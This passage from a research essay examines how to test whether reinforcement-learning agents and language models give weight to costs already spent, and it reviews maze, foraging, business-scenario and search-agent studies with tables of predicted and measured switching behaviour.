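The fork cannot identify every consistent preference. An agent might dislike quitting after it has incurred high costs, without valuing the finish any more highly. If it expects to finish either way, it has no reason to take the costly path. To detect this preference, the experimenter can offer the agent a small bonus, before it enters the costly corridor, for a binding promise to accept a particular buyout at the end. An agent with a consistent preference should refuse, because it already ranks the options as it will at the end, whereas an agent whose ranking will change should accept and later want to break the promise.

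The next table gives the predictions for a λ of 0.1 and a path that costs 8 more. Finishing from the room is worth 8, and the promised buyout is 8.4.

| Account of the agent | Switching price in the room after the costly path | Indifference bonus on the cheap path | Accepts the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking | 8.0 | −8.0 | Yes |
| Consistent, values finishing more after a costly path | 8.8 | −7.2 | No |
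| Consistent, dislikes quitting after a costly path | 8.8 | −8.0 | No |
| Overvalues only afterwards | 8.8 | −8.0 | Yes |

An agent can also choose the costly corridor in advance by mistake. If it learns by one-step updates and has practised at the fork, those updates pass the inflated value of 12 back along the costly corridor, and the agent will choose that corridor because of the error. The experimenter should therefore repeat the fork test with the full-return critic, which learns from the rewards that actually followed.

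A positive result could also come from habit. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in rooms where it always needed a key to open a door, and it kept collecting the key even when the door was already open. A habitual agent should respond weakly or not at all to the bonus, whereas an agent with a preference should switch once the bonus reaches a particular size.

### Whether any behaviour fits some preference

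Calling a pattern of choices a preference over paths may explain nothing, because some utility over paths fits any behaviour at all. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a construction that works for every policy:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Every policy maximizes some utility function, because we can always define one under which that policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about past behaviour, since an agent could always rank the history that occurred above every other. On this view, even an agent that overvalues only after taking the high-cost path is consistent. It prefers the sequence in which it chooses the low-cost path at the fork and holds out for a higher price whenever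 it reaches the end of the high-cost one.

The construction is correct, but it only lists what the agent does, so an experimenter could not use it to predict a new choice without already knowing what the agent will choose. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. By that standard, a utility over paths has to be simple enough to make predictions that could turn out to be false.

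An account with one parameter, λ, meets this standard. The experimenter can estimate λ from the switching prices after treadmills of 0, 8 and 16 steps, then predict the switching price after 32 steps, the indifference bonus at the fork and the agent's response to the promise before measuring them. If the switching price after 32 steps is 8.8 but the indifference bonus is −8.0, the results contradict the account in which the agent values finishing more after a costly path, although Shah's construction still fits them.

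If the experimenter added a parameter after each failure, any account would eventually become a list of the observed choices. The experimenter can guard against this by leaving some choices out of the fitting and comparing the accounts on those. This procedure does not conflict with Shah's argument, because Shah argued against the claim that intelligence alone implies goal-directed behaviour, and testing for a specific preference does not rely on that claim.

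## What trained agents have shown so far

No one appears to have published either experiment on agents with known training costs. Several groups have studied trained agents that continue when they should stop, and some call this a sunk-cost effect. Their work is closer to the persistence test. None of them ran the outcome test, so there is still no direct evidence for or against a premium.

### Maze agents that had no way to stop

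The maze agents of Liu and colleagues had no way to stop, and every episode lasted the same number of steps however well it went, so episode length is not evidence of persistence or overvaluation. Overvaluation could show up in the agents' value estimates, for example as a higher value for a goal at the end of a longer branch, but the maze comparison measured scores.

LEAST, the stopping rule that Liu and colleagues added, brings the set-up closer to a persistence test. In full, the rule is

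stop at step i if Q < ω · m(i)

where Q is the agent's current estimate of future return and m(i) is the median of its estimates at step i of recent episodes. The weight ω is the typical size of the critic's gradient at that step divided by its present size, so a large gradient lowers the threshold. (When m(i) is negative, the rule divides by ω instead.)

LEAST uses a different threshold at each step, so the method itself makes stopping depend on the number of steps already taken. Suppose the median estimate is 4 at step 10 and 7 at step 30, because most recent episodes were close to the goal by step 30. With ω = 1, an agent in a cell with an estimate of 5 will continue at step 10 and stop at step 30. In a persistence test, this agent would have a negative λ, because it stops more readily the more steps it has taken. A forward-looking agent would compare the 5 with the value of starting again,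 which is the same at both steps.

LEAST aims to collect better practice data, so this is not a flaw. Liu and colleagues use separate thresholds because estimates differ between the stages of an episode. With the rule, the agent's store of past experience contained fewer low-value samples from which it had little left to learn. They also report faster learning on two standard sets of simulated control tasks. But an experimenter who wanted to know whether such an agent takes spent steps into account would have to switch the rule off first.

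### Foraging agents with a known optimum

Foraging tasks are useful because the best time to quit can be calculated. An agent collects food in a patch that yields less and less, and must decide when to travel to a fresh one. According to the marginal value theorem from ecology, it should leave when the patch's reward per step falls to the average for the whole environment, counting steps spent travelling.

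In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained agents with recurrent networks in a simulated 3D world with two patches. The reward on the nth step in a patch was proportional to e^(−0.01n), the patch darkened as it ran out, and entering one patch refilled the other. Travel had no penalty apart from the lost time. They trained three agents at each of four discount factors and tested all twelve with the patches 6 to 12 metres apart.

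The agents stayed in patches an average of 15.8 steps longer than the theorem recommends. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't discount future rewards, but these agents did, which made leaving less attractive because the larger reward in the next patch comes only after a journey. An overstay caused by discounting could be mistaken for a sunk-cost effect. When Wispinski and colleagues recalculated the optimum with each agent's own discount factor, the average overstay fell to 0.9 steps, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.74). The standard error was 2.8 steps, so a bias of a few steps in either direction remains possible. Agents that discounted less also overstayed less, by about 2.8 steps for every increase of 0.001 in the discount factor.

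The agents also stayed about 10 steps longer for every extra metre between the patches. This could be a response to the long journey they had just made or to the equally long one ahead, which alone would justify staying longer. Wispinski and colleagues kept the distance constant within each episode, so their data can't separate the two explanations. An experimenter could do so by moving the other patch closer just as the agent arrives and letting the agent see the change. A forward-looking agent would then leave earlier, however far it had just travelled.

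Wispinski and colleagues also recorded activity in the recurrent network of one agent. In some units, activity rose during each visit, and it rose faster on visits that ended early. This signal grows with the steps taken, like the features that could cause a persistence effect in the earlier analysis of learning rules. But the patch also darkened steadily, so the units may have been tracking the remaining food. The recordings do not show that the signal raised the value of staying.

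Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a similar task in a two-dimensional game, with patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. They compared DreamerV2, which learns a model of how the environment responds and practises on imagined sequences, with PPO and R2D2, which learn only from direct experience. They trained each algorithm three times without tuning its settings. R2D2 did not learn the task, so they tested only the other two, for 25 episodes on each map.

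If an agent stays n steps and travels t steps, its average reward per step is proportional to

(1 − e^(−0.01n)) / (n + t)

which is highest when n is about 24, 30, 35 and 40 on the four maps. DreamerV2 came close to these values but tended to overstay on at least three of the maps. PPO overstayed by much more, and it stayed longest on the map where it should have left soonest.

Discounting explains less of the overstaying here than it did for the 3D agents, because the journeys are short. With DreamerV2's discount factor of 0.995, the optimal stay is about half a step longer on the map with the shortest journeys and about two steps longer on the map with the longest. A larger overstay would need another cause, such as the agent's partial view of the map or the randomness in its actions.

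PPO's long stays may have been a reasonable response to its own poor navigation. Fonseca and colleagues calculated the optimal stay for an agent that walks straight to the other patch, but PPO wandered. An agent that takes 30 steps to reach a patch three squares away should stay for about 69 steps, not 24, because it loses more time travelling. Wispinski and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the optimum from the reward rate that each agent actually achieved. PPO's long stays therefore aren't good evidence that it valued time already spent in the patch.

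In both studies, the time an agent had spent in a patch determined how much food was left, so neither study could vary one without the other. A persistence test could start some agents in a patch already depleted by 40 steps of foraging and let others deplete it themselves. Agents that ignore time already spent would leave when the patch reached the same shade in both cases.

### Language models told about a past investment

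Experiments on language models have mostly adapted questionnaires that psychologists gave to people. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B business scenarios in which someone must decide whether to continue a project. Only some versions mentioned money already invested, and the sunk-cost effect is the difference in how often the model chose to continue with and without that sentence. Bose crossed two kinds of scenario (textbook and invented) with two kinds of prompt (one that named the effect and one that did not) and three personas, for twelve combinations.

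The sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B was exactly zero in nine of the twelve cases and at most 0.019 in the others, compared with about 0.35 in people. Naming the effect in the prompt made no difference, even though the model can act out a famous experimental result when told which experiment it is in. For example, when a prompt in the same benchmark named a famous experiment on conformity, the model's rate of agreeing with a group's obviously wrong answer rose from 0 to 83.3%.

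This is good evidence that mentioning past investment doesn't by itself make this model persist, but the test could not have detected a small bias. With 160 responses per version, an effect of 0.019 is a difference of three responses. The two versions matched exactly in nine of the twelve combinations, but would have matched in only about 4% of them if the model had continued about half of the time. The model must therefore have given nearly the same answer throughout. That answer was presumably to abandon the project, since the scenarios describe continuing as having poor prospects and abandoning as more cost-effective. If continuing is worth 2, quitting is worth 8, and the scenario describes a past cost of 9, the model would need a λ of at least 0.67 to continue. To find a λ of 0.1, an experimenter would have to vary the reward for quitting until the model switches.

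Unlike most of the other studies, this one states the prospects in its scenarios, so the model can't produce a false sunk-cost effect by misjudging them. However, Bose tested only one model on sunk cost, with one scenario of each kind, and the model had not spent anything itself.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and found that its behaviour depended on the social setting. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, in which people put more money into a failing investment if they were personally responsible for it. The model played a financial executive who chose one of two company divisions for a $10 million investment, learned how it had performed, and then divided another $20 million between them. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first choice.

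When the model acted alone, it did the opposite of Staw's participants. After a bad result, it gave the division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first choice and $5.18 million if it had not. After a good result, it gave about $14 million either way. In another 500 trials, the model advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a division that had done badly, and it never supported the plan.

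When two models discussed the decision and one had the final say, 46.2% of trials ended in what Barkett and colleagues classified as escalation, compared with 99.2% when the two were equals. These figures warrant some caution because the paper reports the same numbers, 0.462 and 0.992, as the average share for one division in each condition. The conditions were also almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper gives 0.487.

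In the last study, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. It gave that division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in nearly all of the 2,000 trials. The character also had stock options tied to the division, feared losing their job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. Stock options are a forward-looking reason to support a division, because they pay out only if it recovers. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split of the budget, not with a version of the story without this history. A better comparison would remove the history and keep the options, or keep the history and tie the options to the other division.

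None of the four studies varied the amount already invested while holding everything else fixed, so they can't provide an estimate of λ. The first varied who had made the decision and how it had turned out, the second varied the outcome and the proposed plan, the third varied the relationship between the models, and the fourth used a single story. They do show that an experimenter shouldn't generalize from a model acting alone to models acting in groups or under a strong persona.

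### Search agents with dead ends in their history

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) is the study closest to the persistence test. Xiao and Yu gave language models a search tool and questions about small invented worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents. One question asks which organization the curator of a fictional event founded. Four documents lead to the answer through the delegation the curator belonged to. Another chain of documents starts from the event's organizing committee and leads to an organization unconnected to the curator.

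Before a model started work, Xiao and Yu filled its transcript with 0, 2, 5 or 10 searches along the dead-end chain, as if the model had made them. The model then always had 12 calls of its own. The number of calls already used therefore varied while the remaining budget stayed fixed, as the earlier section on the persistence test recommends. Xiao and Yu also wrote a neutral transcript with ten searches of the same format and nearly the same length, which returned only irrelevant documents. They counted a model as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

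With no history, all nine models in this comparison switched every time. The table shows the results after ten searches, in about 200 worlds per model. Each dead-end rate is calculated as the neutral rate minus the reported drop.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
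| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |

The dead-end history caused a statistically significant drop in eight of the nine models, though the size of the effect varied widely. Opus 5 was affected more than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, so stronger models are not always less affected.

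It is less clear that the searches already spent were the cause. The neutral transcript contains as many spent searches as the dead-end one, but eight of the nine models showed no effect from it. The dead-end transcript also contains a trail of names and organizations that looks like progress towards an answer. A model that follows the trail may be misjudging how much searching remains because it believes it is nearly finished, or it may be copying the pattern of the earlier searches. The neutral transcript is also an imperfect test of whether spent searches matter, because people who show the sunk-cost effect usually persist with the thing they have invested in, and the neutral searches were not an investment in the dead end. And since eight models switched 100% of the time after the neutral transcript, a small effect would not have shown up.

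Qwen3-Next's switching had already fallen sharply after two dead-end searches, as we would expect if a misleading lead were responsible, because two searches are enough to introduce one. If the model were instead giving weight to spent cost, the effect should keep growing as the searches add up, though a yes-or-no measure could hide some of that growth. Xiao and Yu also described the same dead-end work either as the model's own or as a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in any model. For eight of ten models, the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often after someone else's work, the opposite of what we would expect from personal commitment, but this difference was not significant. So ownership doesn't seem to matter, although a model could still give weight to spent searches regardless of who made them.

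A follow-up could separate the effect of a promising lead from the effect of past searches by giving models transcripts with the same findings spread over different numbers of searches, such as two or ten. A model that ignores past searches should behave the same way in both cases. Another version could end the transcript with a document showing that the lead is a dead end. A model that had been following the lead because it looked promising should then switch, while one that gives enough weight to past searches should not.

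Xiao and Yu also had the models do the dead-end work themselves. The search tool steered the first five searches towards the dead end and then worked normally. Many runs gave an answer before reaching a normal search. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs reached one, and 24 of those switched. This does not show that Qwen3-Next recovers easily from its own dead ends, because the runs that kept searching were a selected group, like the survivors described earlier. The searches also counted towards the same 12-call budget, so runs that had used more calls had fewer left.

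### Models that misjudge how much is left

An agent can continue for too long because it underestimates the remaining cost, even if it gives no weight to the spent cost. Giving weight to the spent cost can also make an agent continue for too long, but the two errors affect the switching price differently. In the treadmill task, a forward-looking agent should switch at a price of 8. An agent that ignores spent cost but thinks the goal is four steps away instead of eight will switch at 9 after every treadmill. An agent that weights spent cost by λ = 0.1 and estimates the remaining cost correctly will switch at 8 after no treadmill and at 8.8 after 32 steps. If the experimenter tests only the long treadmill, both agents look too persistent, and the one that ignores spent cost looks more so. The experimenter can tell them apart only by varying the spent cost, because only the second agent's switching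 price depends on it.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (*BAGEN*, 2026) measured how well language models estimate the resources they still need to finish a task. They recorded five models working on four tasks: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repair and warehouse management. They replayed each recording, stopped it after every turn, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

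The models' estimates were generally too optimistic, not only on failed runs. In all 20 combinations of model and task, when a model's range missed the true remaining cost, it was usually too low. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this fell sharply only in the last 20%. These forecasts don't prove optimism by themselves, because selecting the failures afterwards makes the forecasts look worse than they were. If every run still had a 70% chance of succeeding at that point, a perfect forecaster would call all of them feasible, including the 30% that went on to fail.

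The optimism did not clearly grow as runs used more resources. Estimates that were too high became more common later in the runs, though they remained the minority. If the same models also had to decide whether to quit, this pattern would tend to make them overpersist more at the beginning than at the end, the opposite of a sunk-cost effect. But the models only gave estimates about recorded runs and did not decide whether to quit. Those runs also had no budget limit to respond to, so the study provides little evidence about λ.

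As with LEAST, the agent's own estimates were still useful for deciding when to stop. Ending a run as soon as the model labeled the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training also improved some of these estimates. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on examples from the puzzle task, and its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further reinforcement learning, only 47% of its predicted ranges for the remaining cost contained the true value.

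An agent can still appear to show a sunk-cost effect if its estimate of the remaining cost falls as it spends more. Suppose an agent on the treadmill task concludes that it must be close to the end because it has done so much work, and its estimate falls from eight steps after no treadmill to five after 32 treadmill steps. Its switching price would rise from 8 to 8.75, and an experimenter would infer a λ of about 0.09. The treadmill room displays the true distance to prevent this. On open-ended tasks, where nobody knows the true distance, an experimenter could ask the agent to estimate the remaining cost just before offering the choice to quit, then check whether the choice follows from the estimate.

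Two of the earlier results differ in a way that fits this account. Bose found no sunk-cost effect in scenarios that stated the prospects, while Xiao and Yu's search agents had to judge the prospects themselves and often stayed on the wrong path. The comparison is only suggestive, because Xiao and Yu did not test gpt-oss-120B and used very different tasks.

### Training costs that nobody has disclosed

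Even a clear sunk-cost effect in these models would not show that step or token penalties in training had caused it. The developers have mostly not disclosed what penalties they used for tokens or tool calls, or whether they used any. Publishing a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B, doesn't reveal the reward used to train it. The form of the penalty matters as much as its size, because some of the forms described earlier should make a model more persistent as it uses more tokens or tool calls, and others less. Qwen3-Next and MiniMax M2.5 could differ because of such penalties, but also because of their other training data or their skill at searching.

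Unlike maze agents, language models may also pick up sunk-cost behaviour from their training text, which includes many accounts of people persisting with failing projects and many explanations of why this is a mistake. Barkett and colleagues started from the idea that models might inherit such biases from human text. A model could therefore persist because it imitates people, or refuse to persist because the case resembles textbook examples, even if the costs in its reinforcement learning had no effect. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show which effects were already there.

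Both foraging studies describe their rewards fully, but neither gave its agents a step penalty or varied the cost of a step. The agents had reason to hurry only because rewards were discounted and episodes were limited in length. Su and Cardie trained their mathematics model with a known token penalty, but they measured its accuracy and the length of its answers, not whether it would give up more readily after 300 tokens than after 3,000 with the same prospects. To attribute an effect to training penalties, an experimenter would need to train several copies of one model that differ only in their penalties, then give them all the same test.
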